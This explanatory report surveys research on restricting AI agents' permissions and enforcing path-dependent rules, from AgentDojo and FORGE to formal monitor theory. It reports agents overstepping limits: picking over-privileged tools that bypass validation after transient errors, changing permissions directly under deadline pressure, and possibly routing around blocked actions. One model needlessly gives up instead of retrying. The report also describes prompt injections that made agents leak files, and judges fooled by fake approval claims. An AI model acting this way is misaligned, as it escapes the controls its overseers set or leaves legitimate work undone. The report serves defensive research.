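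*AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on 60 open-ended tasks that take about seven steps and involve about three applications on average. AgentDojo's tool filter and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their utility. Progent did too, because choosing accurate permissions from a larger set of tools is hard. *ROPE* (2026) later ran AutoDojo's adaptive attacks on the AgentDyn tasks. Attacks on agents using Progent succeeded more than 12% of the time with two of the models, and the agents kept little of their utility. Progent's strong results on AgentDojo therefore don't carry over well to open-ended work.

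With ROPE's own defence, agents completed 44.2% of the tasks that left only inputs open, compared with 24.2% for the next best defence that also kept attack success low. Requests that left the actions open were difficult for every defence and for the agents themselves, since none of the four models completed 3 of the 8 such requests.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) concludes that agents in changing environments need permissions that can change too. An agent debugging software, for example, can't predict every error it will meet. A fixed rule can also be too strict in some cases and too loose in others. A general rule for a payment tool could block some legitimate payments and still let planted text increase the amount of a payment it allows.

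A company can deal with some open-ended requests by splitting them. If an employee asks the assistant to handle the requests in her inbox, it can first list them while it has permission only to read email. She then selects the ones she wants done, and each becomes a separate task with its own set of allowed actions. This takes some of her time, but a list of tasks is easier to review than a series of tool calls. If nobody reviews the list, the people who sent the emails effectively choose the assistant's permissions.

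### Grants that accumulate

An agent may collect as much access as a broad role would have given it, even if each extension is reasonable. Progent's guarantee applies only between approvals, so it doesn't limit how much access a series of approvals can add. Ending all temporary permissions when the task ends prevents them from accumulating across tasks, but an agent can still collect many during a long task.

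Under elastic least privilege, temporary permissions also expire during a task. In the worked example, the agent can hold read access for at most 60 minutes and write access for at most 20 before it has to ask again. The budget limits how much extra access the agent can hold over a longer period. If it starts with a full budget of 600 units and regains 5 a minute, it can use at most 900 in an hour unless the owner approves more. But an agent can leak a file in seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend banning access whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval each time the agent uses it.

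Parkinson and colleagues also propose reviewing the agent's baseline permissions. If an agent keeps requesting the same permission, the system can suggest making it permanent. It can also suggest removing permissions the agent no longer uses. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use shows that an agent needs a permission but doesn't show that holding it permanently is safe. They acknowledge that a series of sensible additions could still leave the agent with too much access.

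Information can accumulate as well. Suppose the assistant reads last quarter's revenue to prepare a report for the sales team, then starts a new task in the same conversation, writing to a client. It no longer has permission to read financial data, but the figures are still in the model's input, and it can now send external email. The company has to clear the conversation between tasks, along with any notes or files that could carry the figures into the new task. APC has a similar weakness because it keeps a separate record of actions for each session. In Muruaga's tests, it allowed an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another.

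## How agents act when an action is hidden or refused

A company that withholds an action must also decide whether to hide it from the model. It can leave the tool out of the list the model receives, so the model plans without it. Or it can list the tool but refuse any call to it, so the model proposes the action and gets an error back. Both methods block the action if the enforcement point refuses the call in both cases. But they differ in how the agent uses its steps, what it tells the user and what the company can find in its records afterwards.

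### Hiding compared with refusing

Suppose an employee asks the report-writing assistant to send an investor the latest revenue figures, but the assistant isn't allowed to send external email. If the email tool is hidden, the model has no tool for sending the message, so it can offer a draft instead before it starts work. If the tool is visible, the model may read the data, write the report and address the email before the system refuses to send it.

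Models sometimes call tools they weren't offered, so hiding a tool doesn't prevent every attempt to use it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard on simulated customer-service tasks. Of the 1,702 calls the guard stopped, 551 did not fit the agent's tool interface, and nearly all of these came from telecom agents calling tools on the customer's device.

When an action is refused, the agent may be able to tell the user why. Yu and colleagues describe an airline customer who confirmed a booking. The agent's first attempt to book failed because of a data-format error, and it tried again without telling the customer. Their gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent then told the customer that an automated policy gate had apparently blocked the booking, and handed the case to a human with a summary that named the rule. With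 the booking tool hidden, the agent could have given a reason only if the developer had put one in its instructions.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognize when not to act. If a necessary tool is missing, the agent should say that it can't complete the task with the tools it has. It fails the test if it works around the missing tool or claims to have finished without mentioning that the tool was missing.

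Refusing a call also leaves better evidence than hiding the tool. An attempt to email an unknown address may be the first sign that someone has planted instructions on a web page. If the tool is hidden and the model never proposes the email, the attack fails, but the company may not find out about it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product developer Vivek Vuppala recommends recording each refused call in a log that the agent can't edit, linked to the user's original request. An investigator can then see who made the call, what it concerned and why the system refused it.

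A sensible compromise is to hide actions that are unavailable for the whole task, tell the model they are unavailable, and suggest what it can offer instead. Actions that an approval could unlock can stay visible. This advice is based more on reasoning than on experiments, since none of the studies in this section compares hiding a tool with refusing calls to it.

### What agents do after a refusal

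Sankar and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal: a bare notice that the call had not run, and a message naming the rule that blocked it, with a hint such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, each attempted 278 tasks with each kind.

| Result across all five models | Bare refusal | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
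| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions the agent later carried out properly | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without the guard, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. Explaining refusals reduced pointless repetition. One small model tried each refused action about 1.9 times when the refusal came without a reason and 1.4 times when it came with one. The difference in completed tasks between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance.

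Even when refusals included reasons, the agents later carried out only 9.1% of the refused actions. They could do so when they were able to meet the missing requirement themselves, such as by looking up the customer first. A removed action has no such requirement, so the refusal message should make clear that retrying won't help and include a permitted alternative, such as saving a draft.

Other systems also send refusals to the agent. *Sapien* (2026) does this instead of asking the user, so the user doesn't have to handle enforcement. *Environment Steering* (2026) also specifies which data the agent should use in a corrected call, so the agent can revise one step without restarting the task.

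Models differ in how they respond to a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that could refuse when a question was unanswerable. When the tool refused and explained why, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 83.7% of such questions on average, up from 24.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%, up from 1.4%. The models could still write an answer after the tool refused, so the test measured whether they treated a refusal as a reason to stop, not whether they could get past a permission check.

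### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

An agent's restraint matters most when several permitted tools can do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested 11 agents, each running on a different model, in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three of the tools are ordinary, and the other three have more privilege than the task needs, for example because they skip validation or expose extra data.

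The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the second call succeeds. The more privileged tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, and its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a more privileged tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 agents did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

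Most of GPT-5.2's lapses followed errors. In 5 scenarios it started with a more privileged tool, in 13 it switched to one after a single ordinary tool failed, and in 35 it switched after two failed. In an example with a smaller model, the agent had to enroll a student in a course. The ordinary tool returned an error message with an instruction to retry because the service was briefly unreachable, but the agent used an administrative tool that bypassed the enrollment checks.

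Yang and colleagues had no condition in which every tool worked the first time. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues later compared three smaller models with and without tool failures. Without failures, Qwen3-8B used a more privileged tool in 8.1% of scenarios. With failures, it did so prematurely in 56.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% in both conditions, well below the rate Yang and colleagues found for the same model.

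Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Safety training:** Training that taught models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably transfer to the choice of tools. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.
- **System-prompt instructions:** They told agents to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same level before escalating. This helped, but the effect weakened after ordinary tools had failed.
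- **Post-training on tool choice:** They first trained models on examples of careful tool use, then rewarded them for their own choices. Completing the task with ordinary tools earned 1 point, and using a more privileged tool too early cost 1 point, before small adjustments for efficiency.

The post-training had the largest effect. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and a small reasoning model reached 18.9%, with little loss of general ability. But the training scenarios followed the same design as the test scenarios, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

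### Showing agents the privilege of each tool

An agent might choose tools better if it knew how much power each one had. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues, some of whom had also proposed elastic least privilege, tested this with the same 544 scenarios and eight models. They labelled each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They compared these labels, the earlier instruction to use the least privilege, the two together, and an irrelevant label giving the tool's response time.

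The labels reduced premature use of more privileged tools most on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model:

| What the model received | Used a more privileged tool too early | Used one at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
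| Irrelevant labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

The first column overstates the labels' effect. The benchmark doesn't count a switch to a more privileged tool as premature once the agent has tried each ordinary tool, even though a second try would have worked. In a task to publish an article, the model, working without labels, switched to a more privileged tool after one error. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before switching to the same privileged tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool and succeeded.

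Labels often delayed escalation without preventing it. On DeepSeek-v3.2, premature use fell from 18.6% to 5.7%, but use at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. Kimi K2.5 was an exception, since labels alone raised its safe completion rate from 5.5% to 14.2%.

A low escalation rate can be misleading, as with two other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks without extra information. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more privileged tools. This was cautious, but a retry would have worked. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that did not exist, in 96 scenarios without labels and 296 with them, so some of its apparent restraint came from failing to finish tasks.

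Neither study supports relying on an agent to restrain itself where a mistake would be serious. How often agents chose over-privileged tools varied with the model, the wording of the prompt and whether a tool had just failed. Even with the best combination of information, five of the eight models in the October test completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a more privileged tool, though newer models may do better.

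In these scenarios, removing the more privileged tools would have prevented their use without making any task impossible. Agents might not have completed more tasks, because some gave up instead of retrying. The labels and instructions could help by encouraging agents to make better use of the tools they still have. Parkinson and colleagues did not test the labels and instructions together with enforcement.

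### Why a restriction needs testing while in force

Companies can often use logs from before a restriction to count the actions it would have blocked. But those logs don't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal, so the count may not predict how the restriction will affect its work. The earlier calculation of 24 lost tasks has this limitation.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that this gap can matter by constructing two systems that behave identically until a check blocks something. Similarly, suppose two versions of the assistant each do the 30 tasks that involve external email, and in each task they send the email and then do nothing else of consequence. In both sets of logs, 6 of the 30 emails are violations.

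The company then refuses all external email. Version A stops and offers a draft. Version B posts the text to a messaging channel that also reaches customers, and in 10 of the 30 tasks the post gives them information they shouldn't have.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with email allowed | 6 | 6 |
| Violations with email refused | 0 | 10 |
| Compliant actions blocked to reach zero violations | 24 | 44 |

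With version B, the restriction increases the number of violations. To reach zero, the company must also block every post, because a check that uses only the action type can't separate the 10 harmful posts from the 20 harmless ones. The company then blocks 24 compliant emails and 20 compliant posts.

In general, let *q* be the probability that the first action is a violation and *p* the probability that the action proposed after a refusal is one. If the check can't distinguish violations from compliant actions, the smallest expected number of compliant actions it must block per task to prevent every violation is

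1 − *q* for version A, and (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) for version B.

Here *q* is 6/30 and *p* is 10/30, which gives 0.8 and about 1.47 per task. The logs show *q* but contain no information about *p*, because the unrestricted agent was never refused. The company therefore cannot determine from those logs which version it has.

A refusal can also help predict what the agent does next. In another invented model, Ray compared the best possible checks that kept the risk of an unsafe episode to 5%. The best check that kept a record of earlier proposals and its own decisions blocked an average of 0.55 compliant actions per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best check that used only the current proposal's risk score and the step number.

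### Ray's paired reruns

Ray also tested real agent runs on AgentDojo, using a small Qwen model as the agent. A second model scored each proposed call for risk, and the gate dropped calls that scored too high. This filter could make mistakes, so the results are evidence about how agents respond to blocked calls but don't measure the effect of removing a tool.

A strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office workspace, no attack succeeded even without the gate, but the gate cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. With a lighter gate that blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

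Ray then reran 389 pairs of user task and attack with and without each gate, and compared the outcomes pair by pair.

| Gate | Attack succeeded only without the gate | Attack succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lighter | 29 | 22 |

With the lighter gate, the total number of successful attacks fell by only 7, but the outcome changed in 51 pairs. Some attacks succeeded only with a gate, which Ray attributes to the agent taking a different path after a call was blocked.

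Some of them may instead reflect ordinary variation between runs. With no gate, 45 attacks succeeded on these 389 pairs in the first experiment and 38 in the rerun. Repeating the ungated condition several times would show how many outcomes change when nothing is blocked. The strict gate's overall benefit is much harder to explain as chance.

A company should therefore run the same tasks with and without a restriction, several times each, and count completed tasks, violations and refusals. It should also compare how often the agent uses each remaining action type, because a sudden rise in internal messages after email is removed could mean the agent has found a way around the restriction. Ray recommends stating whether the agent could tell that a call had been blocked, because that can affect what it does next.

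Such tests can also expose simple mistakes in the rules. Yu and colleagues' software once drafted a rule that blocked a customer-lookup tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, but the agent needed that tool to authenticate customers. Enforcing the rule would have stopped every retail conversation. The software detected the conflict and exempted the tool before the rule took effect.

### Do restrictions push agents onto unforeseen paths?

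Vuppala describes an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. During a test, someone mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. Vuppala doesn't say how often this happens, and the assistant was responding to a deadline rather than a refusal, but this is an example of an agent taking an unplanned route while trying to be helpful.

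The other evidence for displacement is suggestive. Temporary errors made several models much more likely to choose a more privileged tool, and a refusal might have a similar effect. But the errors in those tests contained no information about permission, whereas a refusal can include a notice that the action is forbidden. Ray's reruns test displacement more directly, although they don't completely separate the effect of a blocked call from variation between runs.

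There is also evidence that displacement is often small or harmless. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, many agents just repeated the refused call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped after the ordinary tools failed. Blocking tool calls also didn't lead to more attacks through the text of the agent's replies, which the guard doesn't check. In customer-service and travel tasks, such attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time with the guard and 41.0% without it.

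It is reasonable to expect that agents will sometimes try other actions when one is blocked, but the evidence doesn't show that restrictions generally make agents more dangerous. The likely harm depends on which actions remain available. An agent that can't send email can only use another action type in its allowed set, or cause an effect it can reach through one. For example, an assistant that has only a calculator and a tool that can message only employees may waste time or annoy a colleague, but it can't send a report directly to an investor.

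Removing a narrow tool helps much less if a broad one remains. Suppose a company withdraws a tool that edits one customer record but leaves an administrative tool that can edit the whole database. An agent that needs to correct a record now has a reason to use the more dangerous tool. The company should remove the broad tool first, or remove both together. Vuppala suggests testing this kind of boundary by giving the agent a valid user and an urgent request, then letting it attempt the forbidden change. The application should refuse, and the user's permissions should be unchanged afterwards.

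## Rules that depend on earlier steps

The company's rule forbids external email only after the assistant has read financial data in the same task, so refusing every external email prevents the assistant's 6 violations but also blocks 24 compliant tasks. The rule is path-dependent, meaning that whether a proposed action violates it can depend on the steps before it. Exact enforcement requires runtime evaluation, in which software checks each proposed action before it executes and can use the path so far.

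### Scoring a proposed action

The function that Kaptein and colleagues use for rules has this general form:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1.

The result is still the probability that the proposed action *s* would break the rule, as in the fixed-permission formula. But the rule can also depend on the path so far (*P*), the action's input and the record shared across agents (Σ).

The function must return the same score whenever its inputs are the same, so that an auditor can reproduce a past decision from the logs. An organization can still use a language model to assess an action. The call becomes another step in the path, and the rule uses the recorded output.

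One of their rules gives a proposal to access personal data a score of 1 unless the path already contains a step that checks for personal data. The rule is meant for cases such as a support agent that reads a ticket with planted instructions and then discloses a customer's account details. As stated, it requires only that a check has run, so a check on a different ticket would satisfy it, as would a check that found a problem.

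Under a similar rule, if the organization classifies an agent as high risk, any external action scores 1 unless a human approval appears earlier in the path.

Their rule against data exfiltration gives intermediate scores. The organization labels each tool step with the sensitivity of the data involved. A proposal to send something outside then scores

highest sensitivity so far ÷ highest possible sensitivity,

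and every other action scores 0. Suppose the company rates web pages 0, customer records 2 and financial data 4, which is the maximum, and classes the assistant as high risk. The table shows how an external email would score if the assistant proposed it after each step of one task.

| Latest step | Exfiltration score | Approval score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a price page | 0 | 1 | 1 |
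| Read customer records | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Receive a person's approval | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Read financial data | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the approval rule. The person gave approval before the assistant had read any financial data, but the approval rule still gives the email a score of 0, and only the exfiltration rule flags it.

The organization chooses what happens at each score. Kaptein and colleagues describe three outcomes: the action runs; the task pauses while a person decides or the agent receives a hint; or the software blocks the action and ends the task.

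The fourth rule maintains an information barrier, like the one a bank keeps between staff who advise on mergers and staff who trade shares. If the shared record shows that an agent has accessed data from one side, any action involving the other side scores 1. Suppose a trading agent asks a research agent for a summary, and the research agent draws on a confidential merger file. The trading agent's own path contains only a request and a reply. The rule can detect the conflict only if the shared record includes where the reply's information came from.

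### A small record in place of the full path

A path can contain thousands of steps, but software rarely needs to reread them. For each task, it can keep a short record of facts such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. It updates the record after each step, and the work per update doesn't grow with the length of the path. Kaptein and colleagues say that such a record is enough to evaluate all their example rules exactly.

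The software needs only one bit to enforce the company's rule. The bit is 0 when a task starts, becomes 1 when the assistant reads financial data, and stays 1 until the task ends. The software refuses external email while the bit is 1. Of the 60,466,176 possible ten-step sequences, this check allows exactly the 29,296,875 that obey the rule. Removing external email entirely would allow only 9,765,625.

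The paper reports no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing an engine of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that organizations need one. In Kyvvu's product, agents call the engine before each step and wait for a decision. By the paper's own standard, this counts as enforcement only if the agent cannot skip the call.

### Why fixed permissions cannot match the rule

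Enforcement is sound if it lets no violation through, and transparent if it never blocks or alters a compliant sequence of actions. Software that refuses every action is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks compliant sequences. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) describes the combination of soundness and transparency as the most widely used definition of enforcing a rule.

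No fixed allowed set is both sound and transparent for the company's rule. To prove this, suppose some set is, and consider three paths.

1. The assistant sends an external email and does nothing else. This obeys the rule, so a transparent set must include "send external email".
2. The assistant reads financial data and does nothing else. This also obeys the rule, so the set must include "read financial data".
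3. The assistant reads financial data and then sends an external email. The set includes both action types, so both steps go ahead. But this path breaks the rule, so the set isn't sound.

This contradicts the assumption, which completes the proof. The first and third paths end in the same action type, and a fixed set either always allows that type or always blocks it. Choosing the set more carefully can't help, because the decision doesn't depend on the information that distinguishes the two cases.

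The argument also shows that fixed permissions can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if, after any compliant path, whether the next step is acceptable depends only on its type. If it does, the administrator allows the acceptable types. Conversely, suppose a fixed set of allowed types is both sound and transparent. Every step whose type is in the set goes ahead, so by soundness none of those steps is a violation. Every other step is refused, so by transparency none of those is compliant. Acceptability therefore depends only on type.

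A rule can fail this condition because of either an action's input or its path. "Email only approved clients" depends on the recipient, which a developer can handle by building a separate tool for approved clients. This approach doesn't work for rules that depend on the path. Even if a developer defined "email before reading financial data" and "email after reading financial data" as separate types of action, the software would have to check the path to decide which type a proposed email was.

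### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms had rules like this long before they used AI agents. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash (1989) formalized one for analysts who advise companies using confidential information. Their model groups files by company, and competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst may open a company's file if she has already opened one about that company, or if she has opened none about any company in its class.

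In their example, a new analyst may open files on either of two oil companies. Once she opens a file on one, she can no longer open files on the other, though she can still open files on a bank.

Lampson's access matrix shows what each user may do. Brewer and Nash add a second matrix, with a cell for each pair of user and file, that records what each user has already accessed. Every cell starts as false and becomes true when that user first accesses that file.

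They then tried to express the rule with fixed labels, using the Bell–LaPadula model, a military scheme that compares a user's clearance with a file's classification. With three classes of three companies each, there are 27 ways to choose one company per class. An administrator can assign each analyst one of these combinations in advance, which enforces the rule but takes away the analyst's choice (in later terms, it is sound but not transparent). Giving every analyst access to all nine companies restores the choice but no longer enforces the rule (transparent but not sound). Brewer and Nash conclude that fixed labels can represent either part of the policy but not both together.

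They also describe a case in which an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over one of her companies. The fixed labels don't show whether the colleague has already opened a competitor's files, so nobody can tell from them whether the change would be safe.

The record has to be kept for each person, not for each program. Brewer and Nash warn that if each process had its own record, an analyst could open the files of two competitors by using a separate process for each. An agent could do the same with two sessions or two subordinate agents if each began with an empty record.

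Information can also pass between people. An analyst with access to Oil Company A and the bank could copy the oil company's figures into the bank's files, where another analyst who works on Oil Company B could read them. To prevent this, a second rule forbids an analyst from writing to one company's files if she can read confidential files about another.

Later researchers wrote rules of this kind in formal languages that a computer can check. Bauer, Goré and Tiu (2009), in *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring*, use a logic with operators such as "at some time in the past". They use it to express the Chinese Wall and a rule that a downloaded program may open a file for changes only if it created the file and has neither connected to a remote site nor started another process. For a fixed rule, the time needed to check a history grows only polynomially with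 its length.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. The monitor has no information about future steps, or about what the program would have done in other runs. Schneider shows that any policy it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

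- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, meaning, informally, that some specified bad thing never happens. Basin et al. (2012) point out that history-based access rules belong to this class. Schneider's first example is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. His monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and accepts no send operation in the second. Replacing "file" with "financial data" gives the company's rule, whose single bit records which of the two states the monitor is in.

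The first condition excludes information flow, which covers what someone could infer about one thing by observing another. Suppose the company wanted to forbid only emails whose content depends on the revenue figures. It would have to know whether the assistant would have written something else if revenue had been different, and nobody can determine that from a single run. Schneider observes that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that also rules out the flow. The company's rule does this too, since it blocks even an email about a delivery date once the assistant has read the revenue figures.

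A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one, but it may stop runs that the weaker policy permits. Removing external email is stricter than the company's rule, so it enforces that rule soundly but stops the 24 blocked tasks unnecessarily.

Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. For example, a policy might require that no user wait more than ten seconds for a shared resource. A monitor can detect a violation but can't prevent it, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program.

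### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as stop the program. *Edit automata* (2005), by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, models such monitors. They can hold an action back, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and release it once the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable. This lets them enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

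The method fails when the program needs a real response from outside. In an example that Khoury and Hallé quote from the same line of work, a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then cancel the email. They classify sending email as an action that a monitor can suppress but can't insert.

Whether an agent's actions can be delayed depends on the task. The company could hold the assistant's reports in an outbox for an hour, because nothing else in the task depends on their arrival. But if the assistant has to negotiate a delivery date by email, it needs each reply before it can continue.

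### The 2026 theorem for irreversible tool calls

In July 2026, Ray adapted this theory to agents. The theorem is about a gate that must decide on each tool call before it takes effect, when nobody can undo the call afterwards. It says that the gate can enforce a policy both soundly and transparently exactly when two things are true:

1. The policy is a safety property that permits at least one sequence of actions.
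2. The gate's memory, together with the facts available to it, is enough to recognize whether each sequence so far is still acceptable.

If both are true, the gate tracks the sequence of actions and refuses exactly those that would make the sequence unacceptable. It blocks every violation and never refuses a compliant agent. The company's rule qualifies because one bit is enough to recognize a violation.

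The policy must be a safety property because a transparent gate cannot enforce any other kind. If a forbidden sequence of actions never reaches a point where the violation is certain, the agent could still comply after every step. The gate therefore has to allow every step, and so it allows the whole sequence.

Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows a proposed payment, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it has interfered with an agent that might have been about to confirm. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives avoids the problem. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't help, because the gate still has to choose an action immediately.

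Organizations can often avoid rules that require a later action by requiring that action first. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it with a record of confirmations. A company that wants a log entry for every external email can require the entry before the email. If the entry came after the email, a gate could block every other action until the agent wrote it, but the agent might just stop. Schneider makes the same point about a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

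Ray also considers whether software can check a rule before anyone uses it, for example whether the rule could ever block anything. If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can answer this for every rule. A program can answer it for a narrower language whose counters only increase and whose rules compare them with fixed limits. That language can still express daily spending caps for each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after a user has revoked access.

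The theorem assumes that the facts the gate uses are correct. It doesn't cover how the agent reacts to a refusal, and Ray's reruns showed that a refusal can change what the agent does next.

### FORGE

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a working system that enforces rules that depend on earlier steps. FORGE represents a run as a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each event to any later event it may have influenced. For instance, text that the model writes depends on every message in the model's input at that point.

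The rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. In that notation, a version of the company's rule takes three lines:

```
HasFinance(e) :- ReadsFinance(e).
HasFinance(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasFinance(f).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasFinance(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event has financial content if it reads financial data, or if it depends on another event that has financial content. The last line denies any external send with financial content. The second line applies repeatedly, so it can follow the data through any number of messages and agents. If two agents work at the same time and only one has read financial data, the other can still send email as long as nothing from the first has reached it. A rule based only on the order of events would block both agents from sending.

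Before an action runs, FORGE collects the facts about it, evaluates the rules, and either releases the action or returns an explanation to the agent. A denial overrides any rule that allows the action. Datalog evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer. Palumbo and colleagues say their guarantee requires that every relevant action pass through the monitor and that the recorded facts describe the run accurately.

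Two of their applications address the weakness in rules that only require a check to have occurred. In one, a programming assistant can't upload code until security scans have covered every recent edit, so an old scan doesn't count. In the other, five agents research drug side effects, and an agent needs a supervisor's approval before it queries a US government database of drug labels. The approval is valid only for the session in which the agent requested it.

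In 15 trials of the drug system, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries without FORGE and none with it. They reached the correct answer in every trial under both conditions. After a refusal, agents usually asked for approval and tried again, which raised the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

In a small test of data theft, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini encountered a planted instruction to email top-secret files to an outsider. The agent obeyed in all five trials when its only protection was a warning in the prompt. No theft succeeded in any configuration that used FORGE.

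Enforcement also improved performance on simulated customer service, where following the company's policy is part of the task. The average success rate across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, but Gemini's fell by 1.5.

The results on AgentDojo were more mixed. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model. In the runs below, they also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results. One FORGE policy, taken from FIDES, blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted text. Their own policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from.

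| Added defence | Attack success | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with their own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked the harmful call. Excluding those attacks, the success rate was 0.3% with the FIDES policy and 0.2% with FORGE's own policy. The remaining successes were in the text of the agent's final answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

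The tool filter, which only removes tools at the start of each task, preserved more utility than either FORGE policy. So a rule that depends on earlier steps isn't necessarily less restrictive than removing tools. If one task in ten is attacked, the inequality for weighing attack success against clean utility implies that replacing the filter with FORGE's own policy is worthwhile only when a successful attack does more harm than about 34 completed tasks do good. A successful attack on a payment system may well do that much harm.

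The checks were fast, taking a median of 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor when 32 agents ran at once. Much of the extra time came from additional model calls after refusals. Writing the rules is probably the harder part. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but it may omit a condition or invent one, so someone has to validate the translation before use.

### Where runtime evaluation can fail

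A path-dependent rule works only if its record of earlier steps is accurate. If someone saves a revenue spreadsheet in the customer database, the assistant can read it through "read customer records", and the bit stays at 0. The check on the later email then works as designed but allows the figures to be sent. Schneider raises the same problem with his two-state monitor, which is adequate only if its designers have identified every way to read a file and every way to send a message. Labelling everything as sensitive would prevent such leaks, but the rule would then block most external email, which is almost the same as removing the ability to send it.

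Other rules depend on what a text means. Ray contrasts a daily spending cap, which needs only addition, with a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, which requires someone or something to judge whether a text contains personal data. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, some legitimate and some from attackers. When Ray set the judges' thresholds to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge blocked everything. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the compliant instructions. The sample was small and the judges received only a sentence of text, so a strong current model with the full context might do much better.

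Judges can also be manipulated. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of violations that the judge missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested.

Errors also accumulate, as they do when an attacker keeps trying. A judge that misses 5% of violations has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten violations, if its errors are independent. The company's one-bit rule avoids this problem because it depends only on action types, not on what a text means.

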